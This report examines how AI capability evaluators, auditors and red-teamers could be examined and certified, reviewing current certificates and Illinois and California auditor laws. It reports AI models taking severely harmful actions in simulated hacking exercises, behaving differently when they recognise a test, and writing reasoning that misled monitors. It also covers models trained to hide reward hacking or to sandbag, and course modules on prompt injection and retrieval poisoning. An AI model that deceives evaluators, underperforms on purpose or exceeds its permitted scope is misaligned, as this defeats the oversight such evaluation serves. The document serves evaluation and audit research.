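Evaluators repeat their tests because results vary between attempts. In April 2026, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and it succeeded in three. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version succeeded in six of ten a month later. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap this large about 37 percent of the time. The newer version also solved a second network that no model had completed before, which was better evidence of progress.

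Rare failures take many more runs to detect. If a failure happens in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly that rate, an evaluator would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing one in 1,000 runs and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. These calculations have right answers and will not go out of date, so statistics is the easiest part of the job to examine. Candidates must also notice when runs are not independent. For example, the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company all involved the same set-up faults.

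A capture-the-flag exercise is easy to mark because the model either retrieves the secret or does not. Evaluators often use another AI model to grade longer answers, and then have to check both the grader and the answer key. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a genetics task whose official solution dropped two samples, which the question did not mention. Human experts missed the error, but all five AI models that checked the task caught it. The experts also added an arguably needless formatting rule to another question. An exam could give candidates a batch of graded answers that contains errors like these.

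AI graders can also be misled by the model they are grading. Anthropic found in tests that monitors reading a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Candidates should therefore compare what a model did with what it wrote, and check that the record is authentic. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts examined in that case were spoofed.

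### Contaminated tests and models that recognise a test

If a model saw the test questions during training, it may score well from memory. Evaluators can check for this contamination by comparing the model's scores on published questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. A certifier could test this skill by training a model on half of a set of questions and asking candidates to work out which half.

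It is harder to tell whether a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. Krywko reports that the models tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not really know how to solve this. A certifier could test whether candidates know the usual warning signs, but a pass would not show that they could spot this behaviour in a new model.

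### Interpreting and reporting results

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had said. Anthropic knows its own models well but had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

An examiner could test whether candidates recognize overclaims by giving them a transcript and several draft conclusions, some of which go beyond the evidence. For example, a conclusion might call a product safe when the evaluator had tested only the underlying model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks seldom measure how a system behaves in use. Examiners can grade whether candidates spot clear overclaims, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends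 partly on values.

The reports on the 2026 incidents suggest how to mark a candidate's report. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* says that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. The computer scientist Alan Woodward also complained that the post lacked dates and criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements. AISI, by contrast, named the models, counted the actions and gave times. A candidate's report should state the model version tested, which safeguards were off, the number of runs and what remains unknown.

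### Red-teaming and auditing internal controls

Evaluators usually measure how often a model does something under fixed conditions. A red-teamer needs only one way to make the model fail and can keep changing approach until something works. An examiner can watch and confirm each success, but nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's weaknesses to score candidates against. Candidates could instead compete to find as many distinct weaknesses as they can in the same frozen model within a time limit. Examiners would need to replace the exam often, because developers fix the weaknesses they learn about.

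Software also does part of this work. In 2025, Anthropic described an automated red-teamer that holds hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of the 10 behaviours planted in test models. Such tools shift evaluators' work toward choosing targets and rejecting false findings, as in penetration testing.

An auditor of internal controls checks whether a developer follows its own rules and whether its safety claims follow from its evidence, and may never test a model. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, which would weaken the results. In an earlier review, METR objected that Anthropic had claimed Claude Opus 4 could not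 hide its reasoning on complex tasks without specifying precisely enough which tasks it meant.

Auditors also need to check records. Anthropic admits that its staff sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. An auditor could catch such mistakes by re-examining a sample of the dismissed warnings. For an exam, a certifier could plant wrongly dismissed warnings in a fictional developer's files, just as the simulation for clinical trial monitors plants problems in patients' records.

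But files are only part of an audit. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and interviews are harder to simulate than files. The methods are also unsettled. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 publications on audits of how AI systems' parts work together, and nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. A certifier writing an exam now would have to choose among methods that few people have tried.

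### Which tasks an exam can cover

| Task | Is there a known right answer? | Can an examiner observe the skill? | How fast does it date? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | No | Partly, in a written proposal | Moderately | Weak: a panel can reject bad choices but not rank good ones |
| Building and isolating the environment | Yes, with planted set-up faults | Yes | Tools quickly, basic checks slowly | Strong: the checks are concrete |
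| Drawing out full ability | Only for locked models | Yes | Quickly | Partial: success may not carry over to ordinary models |
| Sampling and statistics | Yes | Yes, on paper | Slowly | Strong: answers can be calculated |
| Grading | Yes, for answers that experts have verified | Yes | Moderately | Strong, if the examiner's own key is sound |
| Detecting contamination | Yes, if the examiner trained the model | Yes | Moderately | Partial: real training data is often secret |
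| Detecting that a model recognises a test | No | Only knowledge of warning signs | Quickly | Not yet: nobody has a reliable method |
| Interpreting results | For overclaims, but not for acceptable risk | Yes, in writing | Slowly | Partial: the hardest judgements have no key |
| Reporting | Mostly | Yes | Slowly | Strong: examiners can check for missing facts |
| Red-teaming | Successes are clear, but the full list of weaknesses is not | Yes | Very quickly | Strong, but only for a short time |
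| Auditing internal controls | For planted errors in records | Records yes, interviews partly | Moderately | Partial: no agreed standard for a rigorous audit |

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group looks for the fault without knowing what it is. An exam in finding hidden behaviour could use models with faults planted this way.

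In a 2025 study, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue high scores without doing tasks as intended ("reward hacking") and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. Anthropic has since released an open-source copy of the model, so it is useful for practice but unsuitable for an exam.

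Taylor and colleagues made the game harder by including honest models. Their auditing team of three or four people received five models, two of which were sandbaggers. To win, the team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90 percent to both sandbaggers and at most 50 percent to every honest model. It also had to support its accusations with understandable evidence.

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. The other side had trained the honest models to have odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could train the models and found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly. The team would have looked much better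 on an exam without honest models.

AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts with ordinary chat access, and in 58 percent with the best extra tool, which sent the model many varied pieces of text to complete.

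A certifier could use similar models, but it would need a steady supply, because candidates know the answer for a model once they have been examined on it. The time each exam takes is also a problem. Anthropic has tried a lighter format, in which a human auditor works with an automated one to examine three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The sabotaging models were not trained to hide their behavior, so an exam would probably need harder ones as well.

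### Faults nobody planted

Candidates who find planted faults may still miss faults that arise by accident. Researchers often plant a behaviour through narrow extra training, which can leave traces that are easier to find than a fault spread throughout a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases. An automated auditor found the bias more often in models that stated it more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. An exam built from such models would therefore be a poor test of whether a candidate can find a bias that a model never mentions.

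Results also depend on how the model being tested was trained. Averaged across tools, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Some tools that helped with the easy models made results worse on the hard ones. A candidate who had practised on one type of model could pass an exam that used the same type and do badly on other types.

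Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so an auditor could not detect this by reading the models' reasoning. A model that deliberately underperforms without such training might write its plan in its reasoning.

The incidents at Irregular show how audits can miss accidental faults. Anthropic says its audits before release did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. In AuditBench, by contrast, the investigator knows that every model has something to find.

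Some skill at finding planted behaviours probably carries over to finding unplanted ones. Anthropic's automated red-teamer, which found most of the planted behaviours, also found some in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state.

A certifier could test this more directly by using older models with accidental faults that were discovered later. When Anthropic recreated an exercise with no solution in scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of simulated runs. Candidates could be given a model like this, without its name or history, and asked to devise a situation that exposes the fault. But Anthropic has published its analysis of Mythos 5, so well-read candidates would know what to try. The exam would work better with faults that developers had found but not yet disclosed, though developers would have to agree to share them.

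## Certificates now offered to AI auditors and red-teamers

The certificates now on sale require much less of candidates than finding an undisclosed fault in a model. Most test knowledge of AI governance, meaning the policies, laws and responsibilities meant to control an organisation's use of AI. A few require candidates to break into practice systems that contain AI, much as penetration testers do.

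### What is on sale

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates must hold its main auditing certificate, the CISA, or have an accounting or internal-audit credential and work in IT audit or advice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sells the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate (AIGP). IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists no required experience and recommends at least 30 hours of study. The engineering association IEEE certifies people in AI ethics if they have used AI at work for a year. The certification is intended for human resources staff, insurance underwriters and lawyers as well as developers, so a holder may never have tested an AI system.

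Several other certificates concern ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A "lead auditor" heads a team that checks whether an organisation meets the standard. PECB, a large certifier, has requirements that include 300 hours of auditing AI management systems (*ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*).

The main practical exams come from OffSec, which also runs the OSCP+, and from a rival training company, Hack The Box. Hack The Box announced its exam in April 2026 in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*.

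| Certificate | Entry | Exam | Renewal | Accreditation | Issuer's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA AAIA | An audit or accounting credential | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2.5 hours | 10 hours of AI education a year | Unclear | Optional |
| IAPP AIGP | None listed | 100 multiple-choice questions, 3 hours | Fee and 20 education credits | Not on IAPP's accredited list | Optional |
| IEEE CertifAIEd Professional | One year of using AI at work | Exam after a course | Every three years | None named | A course is compulsory |
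| PECB ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Five years' work, two of them in AI management systems, and 300 audit hours | 80 multiple-choice questions, 3 hours, open book | Annual fee and continuing education | UKAS | Optional |
| OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI+) | Security experience advised | 24-hour practical, then a report | Three years; the plain OSAI never expires | None named | Sold with the exam |
| Hack The Box COAE | Final test of its own course | Seven-day practical with a report | No term announced | None named | Sold with the exam |

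ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes detailed audit criteria based on particular laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, and certifies auditors to apply them. Because clients can look up the criteria, the scope of such a certificate is easier to understand than that of a general title in AI auditing. But the certificate provides little evidence of whether its holder can test a model.

### Accreditation and training

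Only part of this market has outside oversight. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, had accredited its lead auditor certificate on 18 August. ANAB has accredited TRECCERT's competing certificate. In its announcement, PECB describes its certificates as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", which is misleading because the certificates cover the management systems around AI systems.

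An issuer may also have accreditation for some certificates but not others. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four privacy certificates but not the AIGP. Records conflict on whether the AAIA is accredited. O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in a US government database of occupations, states that ANSI has accredited it, but ISACA's 2025 candidate guide claims accreditation only for four older certificates. ISACA may have obtained accreditation for the AAIA since then, or the database may be wrong.

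All six issuers in the table sell training or license others to provide it. IEEE goes furthest by requiring a course. Non-members pay $649 for the exam and certificate, plus $799 for the self-study course unless they take a training partner's course instead. ISO's rules allow a required course only when candidates have no other way to learn the material. IEEE might argue that this is true of its own method for assessing AI ethics.

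PECB develops courses that its partners teach. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* says the course is optional but can "significantly increase" a candidate's chance of passing. This comes close to the kind of suggestion ISO forbids. The handbook also describes PECB's certificates as attesting to skills gained through its courses, although some holders will not have taken one.

### One title, several exams

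The certifiers PECB and GSDC offer different exams under nearly the same title, "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor." PECB's exam is open-book and has 80 questions, according to *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*, a course description from its training partner Digicomp. GSDC's is closed-book, with 62 questions in 130 minutes. Both set the pass mark at 70 percent, but they may not be equally hard.

GSDC's sales page advertised a half-price offer with a countdown clock and a 94 percent pass rate among learners who took both of its practice exams. A high pass rate could result from good preparation, able candidates or an easy exam. It attracts buyers whatever the reason, so the certifier has little incentive to find out the cause.

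PECB's experience requirement distinguishes its lead auditors from beginners. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor* says that people who pass the same exam without the experience can become a "Provisional Auditor". An employer who reads the full title can therefore tell whether the holder has done the work, but not whether they did it well. The standard is so new that nobody could have had two years' experience of applying it before December 2025.

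### A written exam: ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit

AAIA candidates have an average of 100 seconds per question. Each question has four options with one best answer, and guessing carries no penalty. ISACA converts the result to a scale from 200 to 800 and sets the pass mark at 450, which it calls the minimum standard of knowledge. Because of the conversion, an outsider can't tell what share of the questions a successful candidate got right.

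Candidates may take the exam four times in 12 months. In the earlier example, 20 percent of incompetent candidates passed at each attempt. If all of them kept trying and none improved, 59 percent would pass within four attempts, about as many as would pass with leaked answers. In practice, some would study and others would give up. ISACA encourages both by charging the full fee each time, up to $599, and making candidates wait 30 days before the first retake and 90 days before each later one.

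A third of ISACA's AAIA exam covers governance and risk, 46 percent covers AI operations, and 21 percent covers audit methods. *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, published by ISACA, divides these areas into 17 topics and lists 23 tasks. Twenty-one of the tasks begin with the word "evaluate", but candidates are usually expected to evaluate an organisation's arrangements, such as whether a company has decided who is responsible for AI risks or how it manages changes to its systems.

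"Testing techniques for AI solutions" is one of the 17 topics. If ISACA splits the operations questions evenly among that area's seven topics, about six of the 90 questions are about testing AI.

If a developer claims that its model cannot help with hacking because it failed a set of hacking tasks, an AAIA holder should know to ask who approved the test, what the company's policy required and whether the records are complete. The dismissed warnings at Anthropic suggest that a good audit of records can find real problems. But someone could pass the AAIA exam without having run such a test, and might not notice if the developer gave the model poor instructions or too little time.

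The entry requirement may matter as much as the exam. Under ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, holders must keep their underlying credential active. For a public accountant, that credential is a licence, which is worth far more than the AAIA and which a state board can take away. The risk of losing it deters a dishonest AI audit only if the board would treat the audit as professional misconduct and has some way of learning about it.

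### A practical exam: OffSec's AI Red Teamer

OffSec opened its AI exam on 15 July 2026. Candidates attack a simulated company for 24 hours while a proctor watches, then have another 24 hours to submit a report. They can enter the network by two routes, each leading through three machines to the domain controller, the server that manages the company's logins. They can reach a separate AI target once inside.

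OffSec awards 15 points for each AI target and 10 for each conventional one. The total of 100 points implies that four of the six machines on the two routes are AI targets, though OffSec does not state the number.

| Target | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI targets on the two routes | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Conventional targets on the two routes | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Separate AI target | 1 | 15 | 15 |
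| Domain controller | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines with no planted weakness | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pass mark is 75. A candidate who beat only three of the five AI targets could score at most 70, so every holder has beaten at least four. Finishing only one route isn't enough to pass either, because that route, the separate target and the domain controller are worth at most 65 points together. The certificate is therefore more specific evidence of what a holder can do than the OSCP+, which people can earn with quite different combinations of skills.

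In one module on the OffSec (2026) course syllabus, learners manipulate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) through the agents' instructions, stored memories or connected software. In another, they plant false documents in the collection that a chatbot searches before it answers. Other modules cover tampering with training data and attacking the servers that run a model.

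The two machines without planted weaknesses are an improvement on the OSCP+, which has no such machines. But OffSec includes them for realism and gives no points for correctly concluding that they are secure. Candidates who attack them lose only time. The exam would better test whether candidates can recognise a secure machine if they had to name the secure ones and lost points for false findings.

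The exam is also an exception to OffSec's usual ban on chatbots. Candidates may use any tool, and OffSec warns that the exam will probably be extremely hard without AI. This is closer to how testers now work, but a pass then reflects the combined ability of the candidate and the AI system. Under the rules, a candidate could hand much of the attack to an autonomous agent. As agents improve, OffSec will have to keep making the exam harder, or passing will depend more on which AI service a candidate subscribes to than on the candidate's own skill.

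Expiry matters more for these certificates than for most. According to OffSec, people who pass its exam receive both the OSAI+, which lasts three years, and the OSAI, which lasts for life. Someone could still hold the OSAI in 2040 after being tested only on attacks against the AI agents of 2026. According to Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming*, its comparable certificate, the AIRTP+, is valid for one year, which is more realistic.

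Hack The Box's exam gives candidates a week and covers a wider range, including privacy and adversarial machine learning, in which attackers make small changes to an input so that a model produces a wrong output. Candidates must also write a technical report of commercial quality, according to *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. The longer format allows slower, more realistic work, but a week is much harder to supervise than a day.

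### Certificates for companies and products

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a company, not its staff. An audit firm checks the company's AI management system, and in a properly run scheme an accreditation body checks the audit firm. Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) reports that ANAB accredited Aprio, an American accounting firm, to issue these certificates from 24 April. In Britain, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists TUV UK for the same work.

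Firms that certify AI management systems follow different rules from certifiers of people. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, including rules on their auditors' competence. A firm can use a certificate such as PECB's as part of its evidence that an auditor is competent, but the certificate does not allow its holder to certify a company. A holder who works alone without accreditation can only offer an opinion.

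ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation identifies and manages AI risks. An auditor can find that a company followed its process without establishing that the process caught every serious fault, so even a well-audited company can release a dangerous model.

AIUC-1 is closer to a product certificate. It covers AI agents and involves technical tests of how they behave. In 2026, the company behind it, AIUC, joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to pair it with SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the joint offering includes retesting the agents every quarter. Quarterly tests suit a product that changes often, whereas a certificate for a person or a management system usually lasts for years.

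The pairing also gives accountants and technical testers separate jobs, so neither has to claim the other's expertise. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, calls it promising but warns that better methods don't guarantee credible results, because the assessors still have to show that they are competent and independent. The accountant's licence doesn't show who ran the technical tests or what qualified them to do so, so a client should ask about both.

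### Designing a capability evaluation

None of the six issuers in the table lists the design of frontier capability evaluations among its exam subjects. The practical exams come closest. Candidates in them attack an AI system or use one to help them attack, but they don't measure what the system could do for an attacker, which is a capability evaluator's job.

Irregular's test of whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's database shows how much of the job these certificates leave out. Someone who had passed OffSec's exam would probably know which steps usually stop an intruder and could tell whether the simulated network was realistic. But the exam would not have required them to prove that the test environment was sealed off from the internet, calculate how many runs they needed, or work out whether a model failed for lack of ability. The AAIA covers audit sampling,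 which is related to calculating the number of runs, but choosing which company records to inspect is different from repeating a test on a model that behaves differently each time.

OffSec's exam may test elicitation, one of the missing skills, by accident, because candidates who use AI have to get it to attack well. But OffSec scores candidates on the machines they break into, so someone with a very good model can outscore someone who is better at elicitation but uses a weaker model.

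To show that their exams are valid, the issuers mostly describe how they wrote them. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* describes a panel that used a job analysis and a survey to define seven areas of competence. Four cover preparing, conducting and closing an audit and managing a series of audits. This ties the exam to the auditor's job, but ACRP's certificate for trial monitors had the same kind of support while monitors were still checking every value. The issuers have not provided records of what certified people later found or missed, and OffSec's certificate has existed for less than five months.

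### Why issuers started with broad certificates

The issuers had reasons for making their certificates broad. Doug Forman, certification director at IAPP, hoped its first syllabus would help anyone thinking about "the entire breadth of AI governance". IAPP also planned to review the syllabus every six months, far more often than ACRP and SOCRA repeat their job analyses. A broad outline is easier to keep current, because a principle such as assigning responsibility for a system changes more slowly than the methods for testing it. But breadth also makes some questions very general. In one of IAPP's sample questions, the correct answer is that an AI system is explainable when humans can understand it.

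ISACA began with the people it already served, and its *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* presents the certificate as a way for experienced auditors to keep up as their clients adopt AI. PECB argues that AI has moved from the laboratory into everyday operations, and that boards, regulators and customers want evidence that AI auditors are competent. Far more organisations use AI than develop frontier models, so these certificates meet a real need, but they don't meet a developer's need to find out whether its next model is dangerous.

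Hack The Box pointed to a skills gap. Fewer than half of the people who registered for an AI red-teaming contest that Hack The Box ran with the security company HackerOne completed even one challenge, according to SecurityBrief US. This is weak evidence, since many people register for online contests and never start, and the claim also helps Hack The Box sell a course.

Cost probably matters too, though the issuers don't mention it. A multiple-choice exam on governance can reuse the same questions for thousands of candidates. An exam in capability evaluation would need specially trained models, secure test environments and examiners who could earn more at an AI developer, and far fewer people would take it.

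### What employers can learn from them

Demand from employers would be some evidence of a certificate's value. The AAIA guide says that many organisations and government agencies require or recognise ISACA's certificates, but it doesn't name any of these employers, and the claim covers all of ISACA's certificates, including the long-established CISA.

Specialist evaluation groups need certificates less than most employers do. METR, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, can judge applicants themselves by asking them to design a small evaluation. A bank or hospital hiring its first AI auditor usually can't, so it has more reason to rely on a certificate but is less able to tell a good one from a bad one. Anyone who wants to join a specialist group should read its current job adverts before buying a course. OffSec's *AI-300* gives a starting price of $1,749 for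 the company's course.

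## Laws and agreements that call for qualified AI auditors

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither state requires auditors to hold a certificate or pass an exam. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor but sets only a loose standard for who may do the work. California will keep a register of auditors, but its two new laws don't require any company to hire one.

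### Illinois requires the audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the main part of the Act, whose requirements include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California and New York have similar laws but do not require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

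This is mainly an audit of internal controls. If a developer promises in its plan to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor has to check whether the developer ran the tests but does not have to repeat them.

Under the Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The Act's wording applies this to the firm, so a firm could meet this part of the requirement by having once hired such experts, even if none of them works on the audit. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover planning, evidence and reporting but not how to test an AI model.

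No official approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. The attorney general could perhaps argue later that a very poor audit did not count as an audit. A developer that does not have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for auditors, and it gives no official the power to bar a bad auditor from auditing other developers.

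The rules on money are clearer. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer therefore can't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire someone else the following year if it dislikes the report. The Act has nothing like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, or even Gujarat's older rule that a firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years.

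Illinois has stronger disclosure rules. The audit report must list everyone who took part, describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. If an accident exposes a problem the auditors should have caught, people will know who signed the report. That gives the lead auditor a reason to protect their reputation, and it would help a certifier decide whose work to investigate.

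Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in seeing one develop. They think neither accounting firms nor specialist evaluation groups are ready to do these audits. They add that many of the specialist groups have research relationships with developers, and that the Act forbids such relationships. This may overstate the Act, which forbids financial interests and does not mention unpaid research.

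### California registers the auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors directly. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. A red-team exercise that a developer commissions for its own purposes would probably not count.

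To register, an auditor provides:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of its services, in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

It also pays an annual fee and may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure. None of this tests competence, and an auditor without certifications can leave that part blank and still register.

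AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to ensure that the people on each audit have the necessary knowledge and skills between them. But auditors judge this for themselves, and they don't have to prove it before they register. The agency may adopt further professional standards, including on competence, so it could add a test of skill later.

Some clients will probably overestimate what registration means. The agency must say on its website that the state does not endorse registered auditors. Auditors must show their registration numbers in all advertising for covered audits, but the law does not require the disclaimer there. A hospital manager who sees the number in a brochure could easily assume that the state has checked the firm's work.

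Licensed accountants must register too, but they have a partial exemption. If they follow their own profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence, as well as its detailed rules on audit reports if their reports cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The threat of losing an accountant's licence is a stronger deterrent than the threat of removal from the register, but the licence isn't evidence of skill in testing AI.

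The agency can remove other auditors for any violation, after giving them written notice and a chance to correct or contest it. It can also refer them to the attorney general. However, the agency is expected to act on reports of misconduct, and the law does not provide for routine inspections or back-checks. Auditors give their findings to the client and have no duty to publish them, so outsiders will rarely see anything to report. An auditor's own staff are more likely to notice poor work, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it. It also requires auditors to keep the supporting records for ten years.

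The register may also be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Fees can cover up to the full cost of running the register. If 100 auditors registered and paid the whole cost, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would keep many small evaluation groups out.

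### The cooling-off year

Legislators made the 2025 version of the bill stricter by adding a procedure for removing auditors and explicitly barring them from auditing systems they had helped to build. But they weakened its documentation requirements. The 2025 version required an operating procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the auditor's methods met industry standards, with documents to support any claims of accuracy. The final law requires only references to standards and an explanation.

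The rules on changing jobs also became weaker. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill at that time barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing its audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The second bar survives in a narrower form. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. In place of the first bar, the law forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply to the client as soon as the audit is finished.

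This matters in AI because developers can pay much more than audit firms. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year and a developer would pay her $400,000. If a lenient report raises her chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points, it is worth an average of $40,000 to her in the first year. A 12-month bar on taking the job would reduce the temptation but not end it, because she could still gain in later years.

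The bar might also have discouraged some good evaluators from auditing. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so an evaluator who audited several of them in a year would have been shut out of many of the best-paid jobs in the field. California law generally voids agreements that stop people from taking a job elsewhere, but the earlier bill explicitly overrode that rule.

### What survived of SB 813

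California's other law, SB 813, creates a status above registration. The state will designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

The bill changed a great deal before it passed (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It would originally have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

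By July 2026, the bill called for a standards commission instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member body that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the second. The commission could also run pilot programmes to test how well its standards worked. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every field that uses AI.

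Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will consider existing standards when it draws up its criteria for IVOs. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria, along with procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. The final text does not include a commission, two-tier standards or pilot programmes.

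At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the client's control. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. IVOs may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. The reasons for suspension must include misleading statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

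Clients should learn more about an auditor's competence from designation than from registration, because the agency will have to judge each application. How much more depends on the criteria. The agency could accept a list of employees' degrees, or it could ask applicants to find planted faults in a test model. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will understand the systems, but their employers could be audited and may prefer lenient criteria.

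SB 813 states that nobody has to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law will count as relevant evidence but will not settle the case. Developers will gain less from this than from the original presumption, so they have less reason to commission an audit, but also less reason to look for an easy one.

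### Other proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require audits and license the auditors. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and it could suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to staff and unredacted records.

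The Center would receive the results of these audits and also evaluate AI systems itself, so it could compare its own findings with an IVO's, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Anthropic has separately suggested that the government explore licences for evaluators.

Some other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study, and the trade association TechNet told the California committee about an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. TechNet worries that developers will face incompatible standards in different states.

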